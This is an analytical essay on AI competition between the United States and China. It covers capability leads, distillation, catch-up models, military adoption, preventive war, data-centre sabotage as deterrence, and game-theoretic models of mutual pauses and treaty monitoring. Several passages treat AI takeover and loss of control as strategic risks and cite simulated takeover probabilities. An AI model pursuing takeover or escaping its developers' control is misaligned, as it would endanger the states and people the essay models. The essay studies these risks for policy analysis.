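A seven-month lead is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete in half of attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks nearly four times as long.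 In March 2025, when METR put the doubling time at about seven months, the same lead meant tasks about twice as long.

Epoch AI finds a similar change on its index, where the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Seven months' progress is therefore about 8 points at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one.

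A country does not become four times as powerful when its AI can handle tasks four times as long. The improvement could make little difference to a drone that only has to recognise a tank, but a large difference if it took the leader past a threshold, as in AISI's hacking tests.

### How much does distillation help?

A follower can shorten its lag through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that this could cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold. Chinese companies have a strong reason to try it, because in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

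Distillation probably can't make up for a tenfold difference, though. A much smaller model can't learn everything a large one can do, and a model usually has to learn some of its reasoning by trial and error, which takes more computing power. The leader can also keep its best models off the market. Copying brings a follower closer to the leader but doesn't help it get ahead.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

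People disagree about how much distillation has helped China. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, strongly disagreed that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without it. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports that Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to its own design, and that it made further progress with K3.1 Pro after American companies had strengthened their defences. That is some evidence for Moonshot's account, but the company could have collected useful data before then.

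What would happen if the leader paused depends partly on where the follower's capability comes from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capability China develops at home from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If the United States stopped making progress, China would have less and less to copy.

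### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan calculates how long a follower would need to draw level with a leader that had stopped. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, a. Diffusion, meaning what the follower learns from the leader, closes a share δ of whatever gap remains. If the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, the catch-up time in months is

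T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u compares the follower's progress from diffusion with its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops.

In an example that matches Gan's six-month lag, the gap is 100 points, u is 3.9 and δ is about 13 percent. At first the follower gains 13.2 points a month from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. At that combined rate it would close the gap in six months, but diffusion slows as there is less left to learn.

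| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.2 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 13 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, twice its original lag. A leader that only slows down can stay ahead for longer. It keeps its lead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in this example is about a fifth of the leader's former speed. Slowing down also frees chips, which the leader could use to design weapons.

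The result depends heavily on how much the follower relies on the leader. With a seven-month lag, the formula gives a catch-up time of about 14 months if diffusion provides 80 percent of the follower's progress, 10 months if it provides half, and 8 months if it provides a fifth. If Beren is right that Chinese developers depend little on American models, the United States would have less time to spare.

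Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. The six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time both come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and he chose the strength of diffusion to fit them. His calculation therefore shows how strong diffusion would have to be for catching up to take a year, but it isn't evidence that catching up would take that long. In a fuller version of the model, in which research accelerates, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

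Another way to estimate catch-up time is to extend past trends. In July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview about 9 to 11 months after its April announcement. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have done so in less than seven months. On the Artificial Analysis index that Raschka uses, it outscored Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates about level with Mythos Preview. But Artificial Analysis's other index put Kimi K3 much closer to the frontier than Epoch AI's did. The projection also assumes that American companies keep publishing and selling better models, so we can't use it to estimate how fast China would progress if they stopped.

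### How long do armed forces take?

Even a year is short by military standards. Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that whether a state can adopt a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much the armed forces must reorganise to use it. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan had built stronger carrier forces by 1941. AI software may be cheap to copy, but an army may have to change how it trains officers and who can approve an attack in order to rely on it.

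In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that a technology with many uses, such as electricity, brings an economy its largest benefits only after it has spread widely, which takes decades. In American factories, electric motors drove less than 5 percent of machinery in 1899 and about half by 1920. Ding thinks the advantage goes to the country with enough ordinary engineers to put such a technology to work, which may not be the country that invented it.

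Recent military programmes also take years. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office calculated that major weapons programmes needed almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. Software can move faster. The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017, and American analysts were using an early version by the end of the year. But nearly nine years passed before it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in a day in Iran. A former defence official told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes stall between prototype and trusted use because they need clean data, clear lines of authority and connections to old equipment.

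The Cipher Brief concludes that a lead of a few months means little militarily. That is too strong if the rival's armed forces adopt AI just as slowly, because the leader's forces would still be using somewhat better AI. But the leader would have only a few months to make a threat and get the rival to comply, and the rival could have spent years watching the weapons being built and preparing for them. If the rival adopted AI faster, the leader might have no advantage. War can speed up adoption, as it has in Ukraine, where both armies have adapted their drones while fighting.

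### What if AI makes conversion faster?

An AI lead can already be turned into some kinds of coercive power quickly. A government with a model that can break into networks doesn't need a factory or a new type of officer before it can use the model in an attack. A lead of seven months could be long enough for a cyberattack, but far too short to build the sensors for tracking every submarine in an ocean.

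AI might also shorten the slower routes by automating research and production. If it cut the leader's conversion time from five years to one while the rival's stayed at five, a seven-month lead in models would give the leader more than four and a half years alone with a new weapon. The rival could later shorten that window by using its own AI to speed up conversion. If both countries came to need one year, the window would be seven months again.

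But a seven-month lead could then matter far more than it does today. In Gan's scenario, a leader working at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. The second half of that progress takes only about three months, so a rival six months behind would be less than halfway when the leader finished. Epoch AI also expects the country with more computing power to benefit more from automated research, because it can run more copies of its best models.

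Automated research would still leave delays, because new designs need metal, electricity and factories, and somebody has to test weapons before an army relies on them. The leader's advantage would probably appear first in software and only later in submarines or missile defences.

### Attacking before the lead matures

A rival that cannot catch up in time might try to stop the leader. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell explains why a state might attack even when both sides know each other's strength and would be better off making a deal.

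In an illustrative example, a leader and its rival divide a prize worth 100 every year, and they value each year's payoff 90 percent as much as the previous year's. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the prize and give the rest to the winner. Each side has an even chance of winning today, but new AI will raise the leader's chance to 90 percent next year.

If the rival attacks now, it can expect 40 a year, which is worth 400 in total. If the rival waits, the leader could give it the whole 100 this year. But from next year the leader could expect 72 a year from war, so it would not leave the rival more than 28. Waiting is therefore worth at most 352, and the rival attacks. A lasting promise of more than 40 a year would leave both better off, but it has the same commitment problem as A's promise not to exploit the 20–10 deal.

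A slower change is less dangerous. If the leader's chance of winning rose by the same amount in four equal yearly steps, the leader could give the rival the whole prize for four years, and waiting could be worth up to 528. Waiting also becomes more attractive when war destroys more of the prize. If war destroyed two-fifths of it, attacking at once would be worth 300 and waiting up to 514. Powell's argument therefore implies that a rival has most reason to attack when it expects to lose a lot of power quickly and can prevent that loss through a war that destroys little.

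Better information can increase the danger. Powell argues that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became more certain that it could not accept what Hitler wanted. A rival that learned how close the leader was to a breakthrough might likewise become more willing to act. But states often hold back. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

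### Could the threat of sabotage deter a leader?

Sabotaging an AI project could cost much less than a war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, forecasts such sabotage and proposes using the threat of it as a deterrent, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state could begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

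A short lead makes sabotage more useful, because an attack that set the leader back seven months could erase a seven-month lead. But the leader could keep copies of its models elsewhere and resume work on other chips. Like Stuxnet, the attack might only delay the leader, and the rival might have to repeat it against a project that was better hidden and defended.

The rival would also have to decide when to act. A training run for a dangerous model can look much like one for a commercial product, and researchers can improve their methods without building anything a satellite could see. Attacking early could start a conflict over a danger that might never arise, but if the rival waited for clear proof, the leader might already have AI good enough to protect its data centres. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the leader's progress takes three months, which would leave little time to gather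 evidence and agree on a response.

It is also doubtful that the leader would believe the threat. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country risks retaliation, so the rival would have to convince the leader that it feared losing the race more than war. Covert sabotage is safer, but if it depends on a secret weakness, making the threat credible could reveal that weakness and let the leader fix it. The leader would also have little reason to slow down if it expected the rival to sabotage its projects anyway or use the delay to overtake it.

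## How much more is mutual restraint worth than unilateral restraint?

A leader that expects its rival to use any delay to overtake it has little reason to slow down alone, but it might slow down if the rival did too. How much better it is to slow down together than alone depends on what the rival could do with a lead. *Agreements Have a Clock*, the source of the earlier estimate of catch-up time, also contains a game in which two states each decide whether to pause or advance. The game puts a separate value on control over the other side, so we can vary that value and see how the case for pausing alone changes.

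### What each outcome is worth

In Gan's game, Y is what a state gets from surviving and prospering, and Z, the control value, is the additional gain from full strategic control over its rival. If both states pause, or both advance, each gets half of Z. If only one advances, it gets all of Z and the other gets none. Developing AI lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, would leave both states without Y or Z. Gan sets the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent if neither state advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do.

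A state's payoff is what it would have without a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance of avoiding one, minus its costs. When both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (Y + Z/2) − 0.2. With Y at 1, the four payoffs are:

- both pause: 0.7 + 0.45Z
- only the state advances: 0.8Z
- both advance: −0.2 + 0.3Z
- only the state pauses: 0.6

Gan calculates them for Z = 4, which means full control is worth four times as much as everything else the state has. The other rows of this table apply his formulas to different values of Z and are not his own calculations.

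| Control value (Z) | Both pause | Only the state advances | Both advance | Only the state pauses | Value of the rival's restraint to a state that pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 3.7 |

When control is worth nothing, pausing alone is 0.8 better than a race and pausing together is 0.9 better, so the state gets nearly all the benefit without its rival pausing. At Z = 4, pausing alone is 0.4 worse than a race, while pausing together is 1.5 better. A state could then reasonably reject a unilateral pause and still strongly want a mutual one.

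The rival's restraint is worth 0.1 + 0.45Z. The 0.1 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe when the rival also stops. The 0.45Z is the value of the half share of control that a state keeps only if its rival also pauses, multiplied by the 90 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe. At Z = 4, safety contributes 0.1 and control 1.8.

A leader would have more to lose by pausing alone if it could expect more than half of the control. If the leader's share were 60 percent and the follower's 40 percent, the other's restraint would be worth 2.26 to the leader and 1.54 to the follower at Z = 4.

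People who compare only a unilateral pause with a race leave out mutual restraint, which both sides might prefer. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a 1903 British army memorandum that made the same omission about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money to end up where they started. The memorandum therefore favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build. Jervis says this omission strongly biased the analysis.

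### How the game changes as control becomes more valuable

If its rival is pausing, a state does better by advancing when 0.8Z exceeds 0.7 + 0.45Z, which is when Z is above 2. If the rival is advancing, the state does better by advancing too when −0.2 + 0.3Z exceeds 0.6, which is when Z is above about 2.67. These thresholds are also calculated from Gan's formulas. Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma from the start.

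| Control value (Z) | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival advances | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Pause | Pause | Harmony |
| 2 to about 2.67 | Advance | Pause | Chicken |
| Above about 2.67 | Advance | Advance | Prisoner's dilemma |

Below 2, both states pause without needing an agreement. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, uses the word "harmony" for situations in which states benefit each other by pursuing their own interests. He also repeats a warning from Harrison Wagner, a critic of the debate over relative gains, that anyone who sees states cooperating should first check whether either had a reason to cheat. If the United States and China both paused, it might mean only that neither saw much use for a lead.

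In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each most wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. At Z = 2.4, a state gets 1.92 by advancing alone, 1.78 if both pause, 0.6 by pausing alone and 0.52 if both advance. If it is sure that its rival will advance, it does slightly better by pausing, so the rival has a reason to commit to advancing, like Schelling's parked driver. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a commitment gains the rival nothing, because the state would advance anyway.

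Chicken appears here because a second racer adds to the danger, so a state can make itself safer by holding back even when its rival does not. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes instead that one country racing is as dangerous as two. In its model, a country that speeds up while its rival stays cautious is more likely to develop AGI first, but the added risk lowers both countries' payoffs. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and speeding up alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 percent. Before counting the added risk, the country gains 2 on average by speeding up. If the risk lowers each country's payoff by less than 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it lowers it by more, each country prefers to be cautious as long as the other is, but speeds up if the other does.

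That second case resembles the trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Gan's game can produce one if we set the risk from two racers at 20 percent, the same as from one. The game is then never Chicken, and it is a trust dilemma when Z is between 1.5 and 2. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their game would change if two racing countries were more dangerous than one.

Gan's assumption seems the more realistic of the two, at least if either project could cause a catastrophe. If each project had an independent 20 percent chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 36 percent, close to Gan's 40 percent.

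In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, the game also changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, but it does so because the chance of catastrophe rises. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the game changes when that chance reaches 10 percent. The post assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. In the comments, its author adds that if the loser's AI could cause one too, each side might prefer to pause regardless of what the other did.

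A more usable lead instead strengthens the incentive to compete. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models competition between the United States and China and finds this effect when "wonder weapons" are added to the possible outcomes. Raising Z has the same effect in Gan's game.

### How much safety does the rival's restraint add?

Gan assumes the chances of catastrophe in the game, but in a separate simulation calculates them from how fast each country's AI improves and how much safety research the country does. The main inputs come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which presents them as an example. In that example, the 18-month full-speed path to AI that outperforms top experts carries a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover.

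With a follower six months behind, the simulated chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, and to 27 percent if both do. The leader's pause removes 51 percentage points of risk, and the follower's restraint removes only two more.

The difference is so small because three-quarters of the danger, in Gan's calibration, falls in the second half of the progress towards AI that outperforms experts. While the leader pauses at the start of that half, the follower is only catching up to the same point. The leader then resumes with better safety knowledge and finishes first. A year of safety research, even at its normal rate, would cut the danger at each later stage by nearly two-thirds.

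If the leader pauses alone for 12 months, it loses its entire lead, whereas in a mutual pause it keeps the same capability gap. Over this period, the rival's restraint mainly protects the leader's position. If the rival could do nothing with an equal or better AI system, the leader would have little reason to insist on a mutual pause of this length.

But the rival's restraint adds a good deal of safety when the pause is longer. The leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken, while the two countries can pause together for as long as their agreement holds. The simulated risk is 7 percent after 24 months of mutual restraint and 2.3 percent after 36 months. AI Futures Project likewise expects a pause by one country to gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

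These figures also depend on what happens when one country finishes. In his main case, Gan assumes that the danger from both projects then ends, for example because the winner intervenes to make the other project safe. Under his alternative rule, each project remains dangerous until it reaches the same milestone itself. A race then carries a 99 percent risk, and a 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces it only to 94 percent. Even a 24-month mutual pause leaves it at 79 percent, because the follower later completes the dangerous stretch with less safety knowledge.

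Under this rule, improving the follower's safety research lowers the risk far more than the leader pausing alone does. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader normally does, the risk after the leader's pause would be 62 percent instead of 94 percent. If the follower kept its slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47 percent.

Which rule is more realistic depends partly on whether a lead brings coercive power. To end the danger from its rival's project, a winner must persuade the rival to accept help or force it to stop. If the rival refuses help and has a secure nuclear deterrent, force may be too risky. So if a lead is hard to use for coercion, a country has less need of its rival's restraint to avoid being controlled, but may have more need of it for safety, because even if it won, it couldn't easily stop a dangerous project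 abroad.

### Why a usable lead tempts both sides to cheat

The control that makes a rival's restraint valuable also makes it harder to obtain. If both states have promised to pause and one secretly advances without its rival responding, it gets 0.8Z instead of 0.7 + 0.45Z. The gain from cheating is 0.7 at Z = 4 and 2.1 at Z = 8. Each state also has more to fear from the other's cheating as Z rises.

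The two states may value control differently. How much a government wants its rival to pause depends on what the government would lose if the rival gained control, but whether the rival keeps its promise to pause depends on how much the rival would gain from control. Even a government that didn't want to control anyone would therefore need to consider how much its rival did.

In Gan's game, monitoring deters cheating because a state that discovers its rival's secret advance early enough can resume its own development. The cheating state then gets the payoff from a race instead of from advancing alone. But the threat to resume works only if the state making it would prefer a race to pausing alone. With Gan's other inputs, that requires Z to be above about 2.67.

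This makes Chicken a surprisingly bad setting for an agreement. At Z = 2.4, a state gains 0.14 by cheating, and a rival that catches it does better by continuing to pause (0.6) than by racing (0.52), so even perfect monitoring would not deter cheating. The states would need another penalty that the victim would be willing to impose, such as trade sanctions. At Z = 4, a state gains more by cheating, but the victim would resume development.

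A more dangerous race can create the same problem at Z = 4. If the game uses the simulated risks at the start of a 36-month pause, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent in a race and 2.3 percent under mutual restraint. The leader would then rather let its rival advance than join the race. Gan finds that the leader's threat to resume becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

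### How much warning does an agreement need?

Monitoring has to find a secret advance within what Gan calls the response window, the time in which a response is still possible. If the follower cheats, the window is the time it needs to catch up minus any delay in restarting the leader's own programme. If monitoring makes an average of m discoveries a month and the window lasts w months, the chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw).

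Detection can remove the incentive to cheat even if it isn't certain. At Z = 4, a state gets 2.5 by complying, 3.2 by cheating undetected and 1.0 if its rival catches it in time. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time lowers the average payoff from cheating to 2.5, the same as for complying. With a 12-month window, that chance requires about 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months on average.

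But the states also have to pay for the monitoring. Gan sets the cost to each at 27m, which comes to about 0.86 in this example. Neither would pay more than 1.5, the amount by which mutual restraint beats a race. A shorter window requires more frequent discoveries and so raises the cost. Mutual restraint is possible only if

w ≥ 27 × ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / (C − R)

C is a state's payoff when both states pause, R is its payoff when both advance, and T is its payoff when it advances alone and its rival does not respond. The logarithm measures the temptation to cheat, and C − R is the most payoff a state would give up for monitoring. The first row below is Gan's case, and the other two apply his condition to higher control values.

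| Control value (Z) | Gain from cheating undetected | Chance of timely detection needed | Most each state would pay | Shortest workable window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 32% | 1.5 | 6.9 months |
| 8 | 2.1 | 50% | 2.1 | 8.9 months |
| 20 | 6.3 | 62% | 3.9 | 6.7 months |

Doubling the control value Z from 4 to 8 makes an agreement harder to sustain, because the temptation to break it grows faster than the amount each state would give up for it. Raising Z further makes an agreement easier to sustain, because the required chance of detection never exceeds 70 percent, while the amount each state would give up keeps growing. The shortest workable window is longest when Z is close to 8.

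The relief at very high values of Z may be illusory, however, because the calculation keeps the burden of monitoring fixed. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections can endanger a state by revealing too much about it. A government that feared an attack on its data centres might not want foreign inspectors to map them. If this made monitoring 50% more burdensome at Z = 20, the shortest workable window would lengthen from 6.7 to 10 months.

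A government might also want more protection than deterrence requires. At Z = 4, monitoring that is just enough to deter cheating would still fail to catch 68 percent of cheats in time. Catching 90 percent in time would take about six times as much monitoring. With a 12-month window, this would cost each state about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

The window also shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months while their AI systems stay the same. A follower that cheats at the start would need 12 months to catch up, one that waits a year would need 8.6, and one that waits two years would need 5.7. At Z = 4, the window becomes too short after 18.9 months. With the same growth in computing power, the agreement would become unworkable after about 11 months at Z = 8 and about 20 months at Z = 20.

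Halving the cost of monitoring would let the Z = 4 agreement last until month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent an agreement from the start. Gan also considers committing the follower to as much safety research as the leader does. This makes mutual restraint safer and therefore more valuable, which extends the workable period to 25.5 months.

Close rivals have less time, because a follower with the leader's computing power needs just 4.4 months to catch up. That is too short for an agreement at Gan's original monitoring cost, but long enough at half that cost. A leader's advantage can also weaken the follower's commitment. If the leader would get 60 percent of the control in a race, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement becomes unworkable after 2.9 months.

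### Could the cheat use its lead?

Gan's game treats a follower that overtakes the paused leader as having won full control, but Gan points out that his simulation alone does not justify this. If a follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader does nothing until the pause ends, the follower moves ahead after 12 months. The leader is still the first to build AI that outperforms top experts, at month 39.6.

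The follower loses its advantage because it has nobody left to copy. Its own research is only about 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at the same level, and the leader restarts with far more computing power than it had when it stopped. The follower is therefore ahead for two years but then loses the race, so its cheating matters only if it can use its lead during those two years.

Powell's condition applies here too. A two-year lead would be long enough to carry out a cyberattack, but probably not to develop a new way of finding submarines. If the only valuable uses of a lead take longer than the lead lasts, the follower has much less reason to cheat than the payoff of 0.8Z implies, and the leader needs less monitoring to feel safe. A leader that cheats is more dangerous in this respect than a follower that cheats, because it might finish first and never lose its advantage.

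### What the payoffs leave out

Gan says he has no evidence to guide his values for Y and Z, and the costs and risks in the game are illustrative too, so the thresholds at 2 and 2.67 are not measurements of the United States and China. If developing AI cost 0.5 instead of 0.8, states would be tempted to cheat once Z passed about 1.1, and the prisoner's dilemma would begin at about 1.7. But the value of the rival's restraint would still rise by 0.45 for each unit of Z, because a state that pauses alone gives up its half share of control.

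A more serious problem is that the state that pauses alone keeps all of Y unless there is a catastrophe. Z is what a state would gain from controlling its rival, and a state under its rival's control loses only its share of that gain. But coercion could also force a state to give up territory, pay tribute or accept a government chosen abroad, all of which would reduce what it gets from surviving and prospering. Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly, and that, at worst, an exploited state loses its sovereignty.

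Suppose a rival that advanced alone could take half of Y. The payoff from pausing alone would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. At Z = 4, the rival's restraint would be worth 2.3 instead of 1.9. Even at Z = 0, where the state wants no control over anyone, the rival's restraint would be worth 0.5 instead of 0.1. The states would no longer face Chicken at any Z, and they would face a trust dilemma when Z was between about 1.3 and 2.

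Governments can disagree sharply about this loss even when considering the same weapon. Jervis describes the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to remain safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union built the bomb first.

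## What if AI endangers both sides, or nobody knows whether a lead can be used?

The Americans who feared a Soviet hydrogen bomb expected the harm to come from Moscow. AI could also do harm by accident, whichever country built it. In Gan's game, the risk of an accident hardly affects how much a state wants its rival to pause. But a catastrophe in that game only wipes out what a state would otherwise have had. If losing control of AI could be far worse than losing to a rival, fear of an accident might be enough to make a state want a joint pause.

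### How dangerous must AI be before a state pauses?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a game in which two states each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing when W is 1 and as much as the winner when W is 0. If the winner loses control, both states get −C, a catastrophe worse than any defeat. The chance of losing control is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

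In this model, a state that pauses can still win, because pausing means taking every precaution, which slows the state down but doesn't stop it. The term σ sets how much luck matters. When σ is 0.1 and the states are equally capable, each has an even chance of winning if both race or both pause, but a state that races alone wins 82 percent of the time.

For equally capable states, pausing is the better choice when the rival pauses if

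C > W/(2r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) − 1

and it is the better choice even when the rival races if

C > (1 − r)W/(2r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) − 1

where r is the 15 percent risk. The figures below come from putting numbers into these formulas and do not appear in the paper.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Pauses if its rival pauses, when C is above | Pauses even if its rival races, when C is above | Distance between the two |
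|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

In the top row, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma if C is below 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if C is above 8.9. Between those values, they face a trust dilemma. At C = 3, for example, a state gets 0.50 if both pause, 0.33 if it races alone, −0.03 if both race and −0.19 if it pauses alone. It should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48 percent likely to pause. At C = 5, 20 percent is enough.

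The range in which a state needs to trust its rival shrinks in proportion to W. When W is 0.3, the lower threshold is negative, so a state will pause if its rival does, however small the danger. At that value of W, a state facing C = 3 would pause even if its rival didn't. Making a lead less useful therefore gives states less reason to break an agreement and less need for one.

Making a race more dangerous helps less. If racing carried a 30 percent risk instead of 15 and W were 1, the lower threshold would fall from 1.6 to 0.6, but the upper one would rise from 8.9 to 21.3. In this model a state gains speed by giving up safety, so a state that accepts twice the risk is also much faster. If it raced alone against an equal rival, it would win 95 percent of the time. States would find it easier to keep a joint pause and harder to pause alone.

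### Wanting a joint pause without fearing coercion

The same payoffs show how much a state that pauses would value its rival's restraint. For equally capable states it is worth about

0.12 × (1 + C) + 0.19 × W

At C = 3 and W = 1, that comes to 0.69. If winning brought no advantage, it would still be 0.49. Shared danger can therefore make a joint pause much better than a unilateral one, even if a lead can never be used to coerce anyone.

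This result looks very different from Gan's because the two models differ in how bad a catastrophe can be. A rival that races alone adds a similar amount of risk in both, 10 percentage points in his and 12 here. Gan's figures suit a government that regards losing control of AI as roughly equal to losing everything it now has. A government that fears human extinction, and counts the loss of all future generations, has reason to use a much larger C.

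A state that is well ahead depends less on its rival. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. If it paused alone, it would still win 62 percent of the time, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 15 to about 6 percent. With W at 1, the leader would pause alone once C passed 1.4, but the follower would keep racing against a paused leader unless C passed 3.6. At C = 2, the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome the paper calls "subversion". The leader's own pause also removed most of the danger in Gan's simulation.

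The model probably makes pausing alone look too attractive. A state that stopped training new models altogether would not keep a 62 percent chance of winning for long. Careful development might not be perfectly safe. The model also ends when one state succeeds, so it leaves out the danger from a losing state that continues development.

### Is a race to superintelligence self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger and the advantage come from the same source. They accept, for the sake of argument, what supporters of a race believe about superintelligence, and try to show that it counts against racing:

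1. A state has good reason to race only if the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage.
2. A lead would be that decisive only if AI improved extremely fast.
3. The faster AI improves, the more likely its developers are to lose control of it.
4. An AI that could defeat any army could also destroy the country that built it.
5. The belief that makes racing attractive therefore also makes it self-defeating.

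A state could want much less than a decisive advantage. A few months' lead in hacking, or better planning for an air war, might help it take an island from a neighbour that has no nuclear weapons. Neither depends on a sudden leap in AI. Katzke and Futerman answer that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. But a government would have to know where to stop, and several of the American companies that could supply better hacking tools are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people at almost everything. The argument is strong against a race for dominance but weaker against a race for smaller gains.

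The claim that only fast progress could be decisive holds up fairly well when the rival has nuclear weapons, because the rival would use any extra years to hide its missiles or build more. The best counterexample is Davidson's example of a growing economy, whose lead widens over 15 years, though much of the final gap opens in 18 months. Katzke and Futerman reply that rivals would see the result coming and could interfere, and that slow progress tends to spread across borders.

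Fast progress seems likely to make control harder. Developers would have little time to test their safety methods, and a method that works on one system may fail on a far stronger one. Safety research might also advance quickly if AI did it, but it would have to keep up with a system that was still improving.

Supporters of racing also argue that a country far enough ahead could use part of its lead to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman doubt that it would have any lead to use. A rival that understood the stakes, saw the project and expected to lose might attack it. They think such a large project would be hard to hide, so the leader would be safe from attack only if its rival still hoped to win. In their view, the leader of a race that close could not slow down without risking defeat. Their argument leaves out a rival that expects to lose but doesn't attack because it fears nuclear retaliation.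 The United States considered attacking China to stop it from building its first bomb but did not, even though China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

The premise that is hardest to dispute is that an uncontrolled AI able to defeat every army would threaten its own makers. But even if all the premises are true, a state might still race, as an example from Katzke and Futerman shows. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, leading either to Chinese dominance or to loss of control. The United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it builds.

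Different values could reverse that choice. The government would hold back if it thought losing control was three times as bad as Chinese dominance and China was just as likely as the United States to lose control. Even with the original values, an agreement could reverse the choice by lowering the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent.

Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one holds back, they give it 2 and the racing state 0, but these two numbers seem to be reversed, because they would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. If they are swapped, a state should hold back when it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will, which supports their view that monitoring need not be perfect. The required chance rises to 50 percent if joint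 restraint is worth 3 instead of 10.

They also warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence could dominate their own country as well as others, so a democracy that won the race might stop being a democracy. That is a good reason for citizens to oppose a race, but it may not persuade officials who expect to be in control.

### How the prize affects the danger

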